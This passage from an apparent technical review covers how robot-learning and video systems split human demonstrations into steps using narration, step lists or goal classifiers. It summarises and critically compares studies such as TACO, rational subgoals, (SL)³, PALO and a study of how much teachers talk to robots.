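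A clip can start too early or end too late and still count as viable, so the judges also marked where they thought each step began and ended. They agreed closely with each other. The algorithm's boundaries differed from theirs by an average of 12% of the enclosing section's length, combining the errors at both ends. In the mug's 23-second section, that would be 2.8 seconds, nearly half the length of the movement we are looking for. Scoring patterns by density worked clearly better than scoring them by length, and dynamic time warping improved results for most steps, but global selection made no consistent difference.

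The test does not show whether people name the steps they intend. The participants had received detailed written descriptions of all eight steps and of every sequence, so the researchers had already chosen the division, and the judges checked the results against the same descriptions. The demonstration system also accepted only sentences from a predefined grammar, which would not have included "now the mug goes in", a remark that doesn't mention the drawer. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues end by asking whether telling people to "narrate what you are doing" is enough.

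### Learning from thousands of loosely timed remarks

YouTube cooks aren't given a list of steps to recite, and they rarely repeat a step to help a learner, but there are many of them. Fried and colleagues (2020) used the main tasks of CrossTask, which have about 2,700 videos in total. Different people perform the same task in these videos, such as making pancakes, so a model can compare occurrences of a step across people instead of within one recording.

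They used a hidden semi-Markov model. It treats a video as a row of regions, each with a label and a duration in whole seconds. The label is either one of the task's steps, such as "pour milk", or "background", which covers everything else. "Hidden" means that nobody tells the model where the regions are. It assigns a probability to every possible division together with the images:

p(*r*, *d*, *x*) = ∏ₖ [ p(*r*ₖ | *r*ₖ₋₁) × p(*d*ₖ | *r*ₖ) × ∏ₜ p(*x*ₜ | *r*ₖ) ],

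where *r*ₖ is the label of region *k*, *d*ₖ its duration and *x*ₜ a list of 300 numbers that describes second *t* of the video. The inner product runs over the seconds in the region, and the first region has no predecessor, so its first factor is just p(*r*₁).

The first factor is the probability that one step follows another, such as "pour milk" after "steam milk". The second is the probability of a step's length, which follows a Poisson distribution and needs only the step's average duration. If picking up a mug takes six seconds on average, a region of six seconds has a probability of 0.16 and one of ten seconds 0.04. In the mug recording, duration alone would therefore make ending the pick-up at second 14 about four times as probable as letting it run through the wiping to second 18, before the model applies the penalty for adding another region. The third factor is appearance, described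 by the 300 numbers from neural networks trained to recognise activities, objects and sounds. Each label has its own average for these numbers, and a Gaussian distribution makes a second less probable the further its numbers lie from that average.

Training adjusts all these averages and probabilities to make the videos as a whole as probable as possible, where each video's probability is summed over every way of dividing it. A 30-second recording has 2²⁹ ways to place the boundaries, more than 500 million, but a standard shortcut adds up their probabilities without listing them.

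Without added constraints, the model's hidden labels separate videos instead of steps, because two steps in the same kitchen look more alike than the same step in two kitchens. Fried and colleagues therefore added two constraints. The first uses the usual order of the steps, taken from the wikiHow lists, and allows a step to be followed only by the next one or by background. The second uses narration to limit where each step can be placed. Software compares the words of the transcript with the names of the steps and finds, for each step, a stretch of the video in which the speaker seems to be talking about it. During training, a penalty keeps the model from placing the step outside that stretch.

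The narration constraint applies only in training, when the model learns from speech roughly what a step such as pouring milk looks like. The method tolerates bad timing, since one cook who mentions pouring too early does little harm among a hundred who don't. When the model divides a new video, it looks for the steps it has learned and has no access to the speech, so a cook's words don't affect where it puts the boundaries in her own video. If she wipes a mug and the wikiHow list doesn't mention wiping, the model can only call it background or count it as part of another step.

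### How much the narration helped

Fried and colleagues measured success in several ways, because any single measure can be misleading. In CrossTask, 72% of all seconds are background, such as greetings and thanks to the viewers, so a program that labels every second "background" is right 72% of the time without finding any steps. Step label accuracy avoids this by measuring the share of correct labels only among the seconds inside steps that annotators marked. Step recall allows the model one frame per step and counts how many of the steps in a video it hit. It rewards a model for locating a step roughly, even if the model can't tell how long the step lasts.

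These are the results on videos held back from training, in per cent:

| Method | All seconds right | Step label accuracy | Step recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything is background | 71.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| steps in the usual order, evenly spaced | 55.6 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| model with order | 55.5 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| model with narration | 65.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| model with order and narration | 61.2 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
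| CrossTask's own model, order and narration | 71.0 | 1.8 | 24.5 |
| model trained on human labels | 60.5 | 49.4 | 28.7 |

Adding narration to a model that used the order of the steps raised step label accuracy from 8.3 to 15.9 and step recall from 7.3 to 17.2. With order alone, the model did no better than spacing the steps evenly without looking at the video, and its recall was worse. Narration alone also achieved little. Perhaps narration helps more when combined with order because the order rules out many of a speaker's passing mentions of steps.

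The result is poor in absolute terms. A five-minute video with the average amount of background contains 84 seconds of steps. The model with only the order constraint labels about 7 of those seconds correctly, and the model with both constraints labels about 13. In a harder test with only 30 training videos per task, step label accuracy fell to 5.6% and recall to 14.2%.

Recall is a bad guide to boundaries, as the row for CrossTask's own model shows. That model had the best recall of those trained without human labels, yet it labeled 97% of all seconds as background. It could often identify a moment within a step, but its output gave almost no information about where the step began or ended.

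In an appendix, Fried and colleagues removed the Poisson durations, and the full model got slightly better, with 17.0 on step label accuracy and 20.0 on recall. Modeling durations, as in the calculation about six and ten seconds, therefore did not help here. In another experiment, they gave the model the transcript as an additional input during both training and testing, and it scored 17.9 and 21.9, so access to a video's own narration helped a little. For each second, the model received only the words spoken within about two seconds of it, and that window may have been too narrow for a remark made as far ahead of its action as "now the mug goes in".

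### Speech timing in 2026

These results are out of date, because speech recognisers in 2020 often got words wrong and the software that matched words to steps did not account for the meaning of a sentence. Current systems combine transcripts that timestamp each word with language models that can process the whole transcript at once, so they can distinguish "pour it now" from "let it cool before pouring it".

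In *DenseStep2M*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) used such models to divide about 99,000 of the HowTo100M videos into 1.9 million steps. They first made new transcripts and dropped every video in which instruction that matched the picture took up less than three quarters of the running time. A vision-language model then used each shot's frames and part of the transcript to propose steps with start and end times. Finally, DeepSeek-R1, a text-only language model, used the full transcript to correct the times and to merge or remove steps that were duplicates or made no sense.

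To check the results, people wrote out and timed the steps of 100 videos. The timing score is intersection over union, which is the time both versions of a step cover divided by the time either covers. If the mug goes in from 18 to 24 seconds and a learner puts that step at 12 to 24 seconds, the two versions share 6 of 12 seconds, so the score is 0.5, or 50%.

| Procedure | Overlap with human timing |
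|---|---|
| vision-language model on the whole video at once | 25.5 |
| vision-language model shot by shot, no correction | 32.9 |
| the same, times corrected from the transcript | 42.9 |
| the same, but without the first model's times | 41.2 |

The last row is the most informative about speech. A language model that was given only the proposed steps and the transcript, and had to work out the times from when things were said, did better than the model that was given the frames. Adding the first model's times improved the result by less than two points. Ge and colleagues conclude that vision-language models tend to use times based on the images even though times based on the text are more accurate. However, some of the improvement probably comes from merging and deleting steps. DeepSeek-R1 also helped score the results, and its scoring may have favoured steps it had worded.

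An overlap of 42.9 is still far from exact. The steps in these 100 videos last about 22 seconds on average, so a guess of the right length that was nine seconds early or late would score about the same.

Ge and colleagues also had a text-only model write steps from the transcripts, without the images, and trained a small vision-language model on those steps. When finding a given step in a video, the small model scored an overlap of 26.0, compared with 34.7 when trained on steps that also drew on the images. Without either kind of training it scored 3.1, though part of the improvement from training may just reflect practice at the task. Speech evidently carries much of the information about where a step is, and the images add a good deal to it. Both results measure agreement with viewers who timed the steps afterwards, without input from the cooks.

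Other researchers keep only the sentences whose timing they trust. He et al. (2026), in *SurgOnAir*, prepared narrated videos of operations for a system that comments on surgery as it happens. They used a language model to sort the surgeon's sentences into action, explanation and interaction, and kept only the action sentences because the others don't line up with particular frames. This makes sense for training a commentator, but it discards some of the best evidence of what the surgeon meant to do. For example, "This one's still wet, so I'm drying it" might well count as an explanation, yet it would settle whether the wiping was a step.

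Robot recordings have an advantage over YouTube videos because they include a log of the robot's movements. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) divides them without using speech. Changes in the robot's actions and state supply candidate times, and GPT-5.5 names the subtasks from several camera views. A second pass then adjusts each boundary by looking for the first frame in which the subtask's goal is visibly achieved. This procedure could well detect the start of the wiping at second 14. It would have more trouble with a goal like "the mug is dry", which may not be visible on camera.

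*SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines speech with motion data. The operator wears an exoskeleton whose joints match the robot's and describes into a headset what he is doing, either while steering the robot or while doing the task himself with the robot switched off. Because his remarks may come early or late, the researchers give a language model the timed transcript and a summary of events in the motion data, such as pauses, grasps, or a switch from walking to handling something. The model proposes boundaries, and a person checks and corrects them.

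In 100 recordings of crate stacking, each with five subtasks and so four internal boundaries, 327 of the 400 proposed times (82%, plus or minus about four points) were within one second of the corrected ones. Correcting the proposals took 15 seconds per recording, compared with 37 seconds by hand. These results appear far better than the YouTube results.

But the conditions were close to ideal, with a single operator who had around 1,000 hours of experience and a fixed vocabulary of subtasks for each task. The count covers only the timing of boundaries and ignores any that the model missed or invented, yet a missed boundary is the error one would expect when the operator doesn't announce a wipe. The reference times came from a person who could see the model's proposals and may have left nearly correct boundaries where they were. Chen and colleagues also didn't test speech or motion alone,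 so one can't tell how many of the 327 depended on the operator's speech.

The researchers did test whether the corrected labels help a robot learn. A policy trained to predict both the current subtask and the next movement succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts at stacking crates, compared with 8 of 20 for the same policy trained without subtask labels. It had one more success on one of the two other tasks and no more on the other. The researchers say that these results do not establish a benefit because there were so few attempts.

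## How can a list of steps without times divide a demonstration?

Unlike spoken remarks, many descriptions of a task don't come with times. A recipe or a typed summary only lists the steps in order, so the learner has to work out which stretch of the recording matches each step.

Suppose the list for the mug demonstration is "open the drawer, put the mug in, close the drawer". Three steps need two boundaries, and the recording has four candidates, at 8, 14, 18 and 24 seconds. There are six ways to choose two of the four, so the list reduces the possible divisions from 16 to six. To choose among the six, the learner needs to know what opening a drawer looks like. It could learn that from stretches of video labelled "open the drawer", but it has none until it has divided the recordings.

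The problem is solvable because names recur across lists. If another list reads "open the drawer, take out a spoon, close the drawer", the two recordings should resemble each other at the beginning and the end and differ in the middle. With enough overlapping lists, a learner can work out the boundaries between steps and the meanings of their names at the same time.

### A policy for every name

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) showed how much a learner can get from recurring names alone. They gave each task a policy sketch, an ordered list of step names from a fixed vocabulary. In their crafting game, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood". The learner isn't told what the names mean, but it keeps one small policy for each name and uses it wherever that name occurs. Each policy can also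 choose a stop action, which hands control to the next policy in the sketch. After training on many tasks at once, the system completed 89% of them, compared with 49% for the best rival method.

That system learned by trial and error, with a reward for finishing the task, so it had no recording to divide. *TACO* (Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018) applied sketches to demonstrations. It also has one policy per name, each with a stop action. For any division of a recording, the policies give a probability for the recorded actions, assuming each policy acts during its own stretch and then stops. Training adjusts the policies to maximize the sum of these probabilities over every division that follows the sketch.

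The policies and the boundaries therefore improve together. Once the policy for "open the drawer" has learned to predict pulling, it gives a low probability to a hand reaching for a mug. Divisions that extend the first step past second 8 then get less weight, so the seconds after that point have less effect on the policy's training.

The method makes the strong assumptions that the list names every step in the right order and that there are no gaps between steps, so every moment belongs to a named step. When these assumptions held, TACO assigned about 95% of moments to the right step in a navigation task and in the crafting game, and about 99% when a simulated robot arm entered PIN codes on a keypad. Two simpler versions, which aligned the list first and then learned the policies, were right for 41% and 57% of moments in the crafting game.

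All the demonstrators in these tests were programs. In the navigation task, for instance, a controller drove to coloured points in the order the sketch gave. The sketch was the plan the controller carried out, so a correct division was also the intended one. Shiarlis and colleagues describe their sketches as highly structured and unlike natural human communication.

### Steps as goals to reach

A TACO policy represents a step by the movements it takes, whereas Luo and colleagues, whose boat-making example appeared at the start of this report, represent a step by its result. For each term, such as "collect wood", their system learns a goal classifier *G*, a function that takes a state of the world and returns a number between 0 and 1 indicating how likely it is that the goal has been reached.

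Descriptions combine these terms with three connectives, and each has an exact meaning:

- A single term fits a stretch of recording if its goal does not hold in the first state and does hold in the last.
- "*A* then *B*" fits if one can cut the stretch so that *A* fits the first part and *B* the second.
- "*A* or *B*" fits if at least one of the two does.
- "*A* and *B*" fits if either "*A* then *B*" or "*B* then *A*" does.

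Brackets can limit the order of steps. "Wood and gold and coal" allows any order, but "(wood and gold) and coal" treats the first two as a unit, so the coal can come first or last but not between them.

The word "then" fixes only the order in which goals are completed. If someone collects wood for a boat, mines gold, and then crafts the boat, this still counts as "mine gold then craft boat", although work on the boat began first. Luo and colleagues allow this on purpose, because the most efficient way to do two things is often to mix their steps.

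To find the boundaries, the system asks which division makes the demonstrator's behaviour look most sensible. It gives every recorded action a rationality score:

Rat(*s*, *v*, *a*) = exp(−*α* *J*(*s*, *v*, *a*)) / ∑ₓ exp(−*α* *J*(*s*, *v*, *x*)).

Here *s* is the state, *v* the current step and *a* the action. *J* is the lowest total cost of taking that action and then finishing the whole task, which a planner computes by searching ahead. The sum runs over every option *x* available at that moment, including moving on to the next step. *α* expresses how close to optimal the demonstrator is likely to be.

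In Crafting World, the game that Luo and colleagues used for most of their tests, each move carries a penalty of 0.1 and *α* is 1. A move in the wrong direction has to be undone, so it adds 0.2 more to the total penalty than a move in the right direction, and its score is lower by a factor of e^−0.2, or about 0.82. One such move is weak evidence about the demonstrator's goal. Twenty of them multiply the score by about 0.02, which gives the learner good reason to think that she was pursuing some other goal.

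The score for the whole recording adds a second part, for the boundaries:

score = max { ∑ᵢ log Rat(*s*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + ∑ⱼ [ log *G*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ) + log(1 − *G*ⱼ₊₁(*z*ⱼ)) ] },

where *z*ⱼ is the state in which step *j* gives way to step *j* + 1, and the maximum is over all divisions that follow the description. The two terms in square brackets penalise a boundary at which the old goal does not yet hold or the new one already does.

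Trying every division would take too long, because a five-minute recording with ten steps has more than 40 quadrillion of them, even if boundaries can only fall on whole seconds. The system instead uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. For each moment and each step, it calculates the best score that the rest of the recording can reach if that step is under way. It works backwards from the end, so at each moment it only has to compare staying in the step with moving to the next one. For the five-minute recording, it fills in a table of 3,000 entries.

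During training, the system repeats this calculation and adjusts the goal classifiers to raise the scores. It also adjusts the classifiers so that each recording's own description scores higher than randomly chosen ones.

### Scoring the six divisions of the mug recording

Suppose the classifiers for the three names are already trained, and output 0.99 when a goal holds and 0.01 when it doesn't. The first boundary must fall when the drawer is open and the mug is not yet inside, which is true of three of the four candidates: 8, 14 and 18 seconds. The second boundary must fall when the mug is in the drawer and the drawer is not yet closed, which is true only at 24 seconds.

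| Boundaries | "open the drawer" | "put the mug in" | "close the drawer" | Mug inside at the second boundary? | Score from the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 0–8 | 8–14 | 14–30 | no | −4.64 |
| 8 and 18 | 0–8 | 8–18 | 18–30 | no | −4.64 |
| 8 and 24 | 0–8 | 8–24 | 24–30 | yes | −0.04 |
| 14 and 18 | 0–14 | 14–18 | 18–30 | no | −4.64 |
| 14 and 24 | 0–14 | 14–24 | 24–30 | yes | −0.04 |
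| 18 and 24 | 0–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 | yes | −0.04 |

The three remaining divisions differ in when "open the drawer" ends. Rationality does little to distinguish them, because "then" is loose, and picking up the mug at second 10 is sensible whether or not the learner thinks the drawer step is over. But once the drawer is open, moving on is one more good option at every moment, which makes the recorded action slightly less probable. The score is therefore highest for the division that moves on as early as possible, at seconds 8 and 24.

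That answer is reasonable, and it matches one reading of her remarks in the first section, where putting the mug away was a single step from 8 to 24 seconds. But the boundary at 8 seconds comes from how the score treats delay, and nothing in the recording shows that her second step began there.

The method can't add a step that the list omits, so it must also assign the four seconds of wiping to opening the drawer, putting the mug in or closing the drawer. The wiping looks irrational in all three, since the shortest way to do any of them doesn't involve a cloth. If each second lowers the score by 0.1, the wiping lowers it by about 0.4 wherever it falls. This penalty is the same for every division, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The winning division puts the wiping inside "put the mug in".

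Training could then remove the penalty in an unwelcome way, by making the omitted step part of what the name means. If the system can observe whether a mug is wet, and she wipes a wet mug in every recording, then a classifier for "put the mug in" that requires a *dry* mug in the drawer makes the wiping look rational. Something similar can happen in Crafting World, where Luo and colleagues point out that two classifiers for "mine wood" would serve a planner equally well. One checks only that there is wood in the inventory. The other also requires a tree on the map and an axe in the inventory, which no speaker would think of as part of the goal.

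This may not be a problem for the robot. A planner whose goal is a dry mug in the drawer will wipe wet mugs and leave dry ones alone, which is correct if she wiped hers because it was wet. If she routinely wipes every mug, the planner will skip a step she meant to teach. A TACO policy trained on the same recordings would have learned the wiping as a movement, and since the recordings include no dry mugs, it might well wipe dry ones too.

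### What the success rates measure

Luo and colleagues trained their system on 26 basic tasks and 26 compositional ones in Crafting World, with 400 demonstrations of each. They tested it on new maps, with compositions from training and 12 unseen ones, one of which has 14 terms. A second test used Playroom, where a simulated robot moves among six objects such as a ball and a light switch. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

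| Method | Crafting World, seen | Crafting World, new | Playroom, seen | Playroom, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational subgoals | 99.6 | 97.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 |
| inverse reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 1.8 | 28.3 | 9.6 |
| behaviour cloning | 11.2 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| behaviour cloning, one policy per step | 5.2 | 0.3 | 38.2 | 31.5 |

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Behaviour cloning copies her actions. The version in the last row also divides each recording by finding which step's policy best predicts the actions in each stretch, much as TACO does.

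The gap is very large, but we can't tell from it how much of the advantage comes from better boundaries. At test time, the rational-subgoals system uses a model of how the game responds to each action to search for a plan, whereas the cloned policies act without searching. The table also reports how many tasks were completed, not how accurately the boundaries were placed. A system that has learned the right goals could complete every task even if its boundaries are a little early or late.

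The data were also unusually clean. The researchers generated nearly optimal demonstrations for tasks they had already written in their formal language, so each description matched its recording. No demonstration included an extra action, such as wiping something, that the description left out. That probably also explains why the results barely changed for values of *α* between 0.1 and 10, since *α* controls how much the method tolerates departures from the description and these demonstrations had none.

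### When only some recordings have a list

Writing a list for every recording is tedious, so Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, tried using lists for only about a tenth of them. They used ALFRED, the simulated housework dataset, with 2,000 demonstrations that had lists in ordinary English, without times, and 19,000 that had no lists.

Their method, (SL)³, trains two models. A controller turns a goal into a series of step descriptions, such as "Find the apple" and "pick up the apple on the table", and an executor turns each description into actions. Training repeats three operations:

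1. **Segmenting.** With the descriptions fixed, a dynamic programme finds the boundaries at which the executor best predicts the recorded actions. Every action must belong to some description, in order, as in TACO.
2. **Labelling.** With the boundaries fixed, another network generates a description for each segment of the recordings that have no list. It works from the goal, the actions in the segment and the actions in the one after it. Recordings that came with a list keep it.
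3. **Updating.** The controller and the executor train on the result.

In the first round the executor is untrained, so its predictions can't guide the segmenting. Sharma and colleagues instead start with a simple statistical model that uses only the sequence of actions. It assigns each action to one of three hidden states, and they put a boundary wherever the state changes. This segmentation already matched the true segments for 87.9% of actions, without using language. Only about a fifth of the actions in ALFRED handle objects and most of the rest are navigation, so many boundaries probably fall where the agent stops navigating and starts handling objects. Language has less to add when the actions already reveal so many of the boundaries.

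The researchers then measured how often the executor reproduced the actions of a whole subtask exactly:

| Training data | Subtasks reproduced |
|---|---|
| lists for 10% of recordings | 56% |
| the same, without inferring the missing lists | 52% |
| lists for all recordings | 58% |
| true boundaries supplied | 65% |

Lists for the other 90% of recordings raised the figure by two points, while the true times of the steps raised it to 65%. So on this dataset, knowing when the steps happened helped more than having about ten times as many descriptions of them. TACO, by contrast, nearly matched a method that had the true boundaries, and beat it on one task. One likely reason for the difference is that a fixed symbol such as "7" on a keypad always refers to the same thing, while ALFRED's annotators phrased the same step in many ways.

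(SL)³ completed no entire tasks by itself. It completed 16.1% with a navigation module from another system and 40.4% with a planner that had access to the true map. Sharma and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations, in which nobody explores the house because the program that generated them knew where everything was. A learner therefore can't learn from them how to search for an apple. The researchers also replaced detailed walking directions in the lists with phrases like "find the apple", which they took from the plans behind the demonstrations. Some of the words in the lists therefore came from the demonstrator's own plan, which is rarely available when the demonstrator is a person.

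A recording without a list is more likely to get a separate step for the wiping than one with the list "open the drawer, put the mug in, close the drawer", which has to keep those three names. Without a list, the first round could place boundaries at 14 and 18 seconds, and the labelling network could supply "wipe" if the word occurs in other people's lists.

### Choosing among several lists

A model can propose lists of steps if nobody has written one. In *Policy Adaptation via Language Optimization*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this on a real robot arm with eight unfamiliar tasks, such as sweeping up sweets with a towel or putting a toy beet in a drawer. The arm already had a policy that followed short commands. For each task, they recorded five demonstrations, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model, proposed candidate lists of steps from the instruction and an image of the scene.

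The method, called PALO, chooses the list and the boundaries together. For each candidate list, it tries many random divisions of each demonstration. It measures the squared difference between the recorded movements and those the existing policy would have made if given those steps at those times. The robot follows the list with the smallest total error.

The robot succeeded in 71.3% of attempts, compared with 26.3% for the best policy that did not use the demonstrations. Performance fell substantially when the researchers divided every demonstration into equal parts instead of searching for boundaries. It also fell when they took a list of steps from GPT-4o without checking it against the demonstrations. So demonstrations can help to choose the steps as well as the boundaries between them.

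The chosen list is good evidence of which instructions the robot needs, but weak evidence of how the person steering it meant to divide the task. It is the list that the existing policy follows most accurately, and part of each step is a command like "move the gripper left". Someone clearing up sweets may never think in such terms. Myers and colleagues report that their method copes with proposed instructions that may not make logical sense, which no demonstrator would have had in mind.

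PALO also assumes that one list fits all five demonstrations and that only the times of the steps differ. If the mug was wet in two recordings and dry in three, the list has to include wiping for all five or for none.

By 2026, researchers were labelling existing robot data by first having a model write the list of steps. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, discussed earlier, does this and then looks for each subtask in the video. Its boundaries depend on what a vision-language model can recognize in the video, whereas PALO's depend on what a robot policy can do. Neither method uses the demonstrator's own list.

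### Lists that do not fit

Shiarlis and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues all used lists that fitted their recordings, so the effect of a bad list has to be inferred from the rules of each method. That effect depends on what is wrong with the list.

An omitted step becomes part of a neighbouring one, as the wiping did. The model of Fried and colleagues in the previous section could have labelled it "background", but that would have put the wiping in the same category as a greeting to the viewers. Luo and colleagues have a tool that fills gaps, but they use it for planning, not for dividing recordings. Their system counts how often one subgoal comes before another in the training data. Given only the goal "craft a boat", it can propose getting an axe and mining wood first. On the harder tasks, this reduced the search needed for a 70% success rate from 19,220 states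 to 4,311. The same counts could be used to suggest a step that a speaker forgot to mention if another description named it, but not to suggest wiping if everyone leaves it out.

An extra step in the list causes a different problem. Suppose the list includes "dry the mug" but the mug was dry all along. TACO must still assign that step at least one moment of the recording, and will train its drying policy on whatever she was doing then. With rational subgoals, the goal has to be false before the step and true after it, so every division incurs a heavy penalty. A low score for all divisions is a warning that the list and the recording don't match, though it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

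The list can be in the wrong order because people don't always mention steps in the order they do them. "Put the mug in the drawer, but open it first" could easily become the list "put the mug in, open the drawer, close the drawer". TACO would assign the beginning of the recording to "put the mug in" and train the policy for that step to open drawers. Rational subgoals can do better if someone joins the three names with "and". There are then six possible orders and six pairs of boundaries, which make 36 combinations, and only the correct order passes the tests. For example, "open the drawer" can't come after "put the mug in", because the drawer is already open by the time the mug is inside.

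This works because every step in the list leaves a visible change, so it wouldn't help with wiping a mug that was already dry. Joining *n* steps with "and" also requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ × *n* copies of steps in the system's internal map of the task, which grows from 12 copies for three steps to 5,120 for ten.

A list that mixes levels of detail is harder to repair. In the first section, one person guiding a robot arm summarised the whole job before going into details. A transcript of someone doing the same with the mug might give the list "put the mug away, open the drawer, put the mug in, close the drawer". The first name covers the other three, but an ordered list can't show that. TACO would assign the opening seconds to "put the mug away" and push the remaining names later. With rational subgoals, no division passes, because the mug isn't away until the drawer closes at second 30, which leaves no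 time for the other steps. Brackets can group steps, but whoever adds them must already know the grouping.

ALFRED avoids the problem because each demonstration was generated from a plan that already defined the steps. The wording of the instructions still varies a great deal. In one plan from the (SL)³ controller, the instruction for the first apple is "Heat the apple in the microwave". For the second apple, a single instruction covers opening the microwave, putting the apple in, closing the door, heating it and taking it out again. If a person had typed that instruction as five lines, each of these methods would have looked for five steps in the recording instead of one.

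## How often do people say what they are doing as they do it?

The methods in the last two sections need people to name their steps, and some also need them to name each step at about the time they do it. How often people do this depends heavily on the setting. Someone teaching a robot in a laboratory may talk almost constantly, whereas most sentences in a cooking video don't describe anything viewers can see.

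### Talking to a robot

Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, recorded students teaching two tasks to a Sawyer robot arm. In one task, they pressed a button to unlock a box, took out a green object, closed the box and put the object on top. In the other, they cut a wooden banana into three pieces with a wooden knife. Each student demonstrated each task once by guiding the robot's arm and once with their own hands in front of cameras (a "video demonstration").

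All the students knew that the robot could watch and listen to them. The researchers also asked half of them to use speech to communicate their intentions. Twenty people took part, but network problems spoiled the data from two, which left nine in each group. Speech filled these shares of the demonstrations:

| | Asked to narrate | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Video demonstration | 90% | 58% |
| Guided arm | 72% | 28% |

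Saran and colleagues had expected the request to make little difference, because earlier research suggested that people talk anyway when a task is hard. They had also expected more talk with the guided arm, which takes more effort, but found less. They explain that people often struggled to position the arm and stopped talking while they concentrated.

People who were not asked to narrate varied widely in how much they talked. The 58% average has a standard error of 14 points, which for nine people implies a standard deviation of about 42 points, close to the maximum possible for a share with this average. Some of the nine must have talked nearly all the time and others hardly at all. In the group that was asked, the standard deviation was only about 10 points. The request therefore seems to work mainly by getting quiet people to talk (it may also change how they perform the task, which a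 later section covers). The woman with the mug speaks for three of her 30 seconds. If nobody asked her to narrate, her silence during the wiping may only mean that she is a quiet person.

### Speech in the gaps and during mistakes

A learner that uses speech to find steps needs people to talk more during steps than between them. Annotators marked when each subtask started and ended, using a list of 18 subtasks for the box and nine for the banana. They also marked errors, such as dropping an object or forgetting a step. The next table shows the percentage of time that people spent talking during subtasks, between subtasks and during errors. Video demonstrations contained too few errors to analyse.

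| | During subtasks | In gaps between them | During errors | Outside errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, asked | 90 | 42 | | |
| Video, not asked | 50 | 21 | | |
| Guided arm, asked | 68 | 62 | 57 | 70 |
| Guided arm, not asked | 31 | 23 | 21 | 32 |

The differences in speech between subtasks and gaps are statistically significant only for the video demonstrations. Among people asked to narrate, subtasks filled 91% of the time in those demonstrations. Based on the averages, a learner that hears speech can raise its estimate of the probability that a subtask is under way to about 95%, while silence lowers it to about 61%. With the guided arm, subtasks filled 85% of the time, and speech raises the probability to 86% while silence lowers it to 83%. A pause is therefore some evidence of a gap when people work with their own hands, but almost none when they steer a robot.

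People guiding the arm also talked less during errors, although the difference is significant only for the group that was asked to talk. Saran and colleagues suggest that people fall silent when they struggle. This fits better than their other explanation, that most of a demonstration is free of errors. The amount of error-free time can't be the reason, because the figures already give the share of error time and of error-free time that people spent talking. Less talk during errors is a problem for a learner, because the motion is then a poor guide to the plan and there are fewer words to make up for it.

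The words and sounds that do accompany errors may still be useful. In the group that was asked, annotators heard surprise during 19% of error time and 4% of the remaining time, and frustration during 15% and 1% respectively. But with nine people, neither difference is statistically significant. Some people said "oops!", and if the demonstrator says this as the mug slips, the learner has good evidence that dropping it was not one of her steps.

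None of these figures measures what share of the steps people named. The study compared the variety of words in subtasks and gaps and found no significant difference, but that doesn't show whether someone mentions grasping while grasping. The researchers also chose the subtasks themselves, as units for which a robot could learn a policy. One is "Move arm towards the knife", which few people would think of as a step.

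### Can a program hear the steps?

Saran and colleagues trained a program to decide, for each second of a recording, whether a subtask was under way. They used only the demonstrations by people who had been asked to narrate. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the program's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The scores evidently average the results for subtasks and for the gaps between them, because a program that always gives the same answer scores below 0.5, even though subtasks fill most of the time.

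| What the program received | Box, video | Box, guided arm | Banana, video | Banana, guided arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (always the same answer) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| annotators' labels for the speech | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| computed features of the speech | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| images | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| images and computed features | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

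The annotators' speech labels can reveal where the subtasks are, because the annotators attached them to subtasks and errors that they had already marked. The labels describe the manner of speaking, for example as frustrated, surprised or normal. In this group's video demonstrations, people talked during 42% of the gap time, but the label "normal speech" covers only 0.5% of the gap time, compared with 92% of the subtask time.

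The computed features, which include pitch, loudness, pauses and words per second, are a fairer test, and they score well above the constant answer. But adding them to the images helped only slightly with the guided arm and made the results worse for the video demonstrations. For detecting errors, they scored 0.56 and 0.55, compared with 0.72 and 0.67 for images. The researchers split their samples into training and test data at random, so the program had probably trained on other moments from the same demonstrations, which makes all these scores higher than they would be for a new person.

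Even a perfect detector of this kind would find few boundaries, because it indicates only whether a subtask is going on, not which one. In the mug recording, the five movements follow one another without a gap, so a perfect detector would label all 30 seconds "subtask" and find none of the four candidate boundaries.

### Speech that does not match the picture

The people in Saran and colleagues' study were talking to a robot, and half of them were trying to convey their intentions to it. People who make instructional videos also want to entertain their viewers, and they can assume that viewers will work out which remarks go with which actions. This leads to several kinds of mismatch between remarks and actions, which are easiest to compare using the mug example.

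| Mismatch | Example | What the video shows |
|---|---|---|
| speech before or after the act | "now the mug goes in", five seconds early | the act, at another time |
| an alternative that nobody performs | "you could also hang it on a hook" | no such act |
| talk about something else | "my sister gave me this mug" | perhaps the mug, but no such act |
| a step that nobody mentions | silence during the wiping | an act without a sentence |

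Speech can also follow a different order from the actions, and some sentences fit several moments equally well. *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) points out that neighbouring clips in HowTo100M, each about four seconds long, often show much the same thing. If the woman says "like this" while lowering the mug, the words fit any part of the movement, and a learner gains little by choosing one part over another.

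Whether a sentence counts as a mismatch depends on whether it must describe the action on screen or only be relevant to the scene. *What You Say Is What You Show* makes this distinction, and its examples of narration that is only relevant include a warning not to wrinkle the paper while folding it. Similarly, "Our pizza is ready" is relevant to a video of a pizza coming out of the oven, and it can be matched to an exact moment, but it doesn't describe an action. Studies that require only relevance find more matches, and readers can easily mistake their figures for measures of how often people describe what they are doing.

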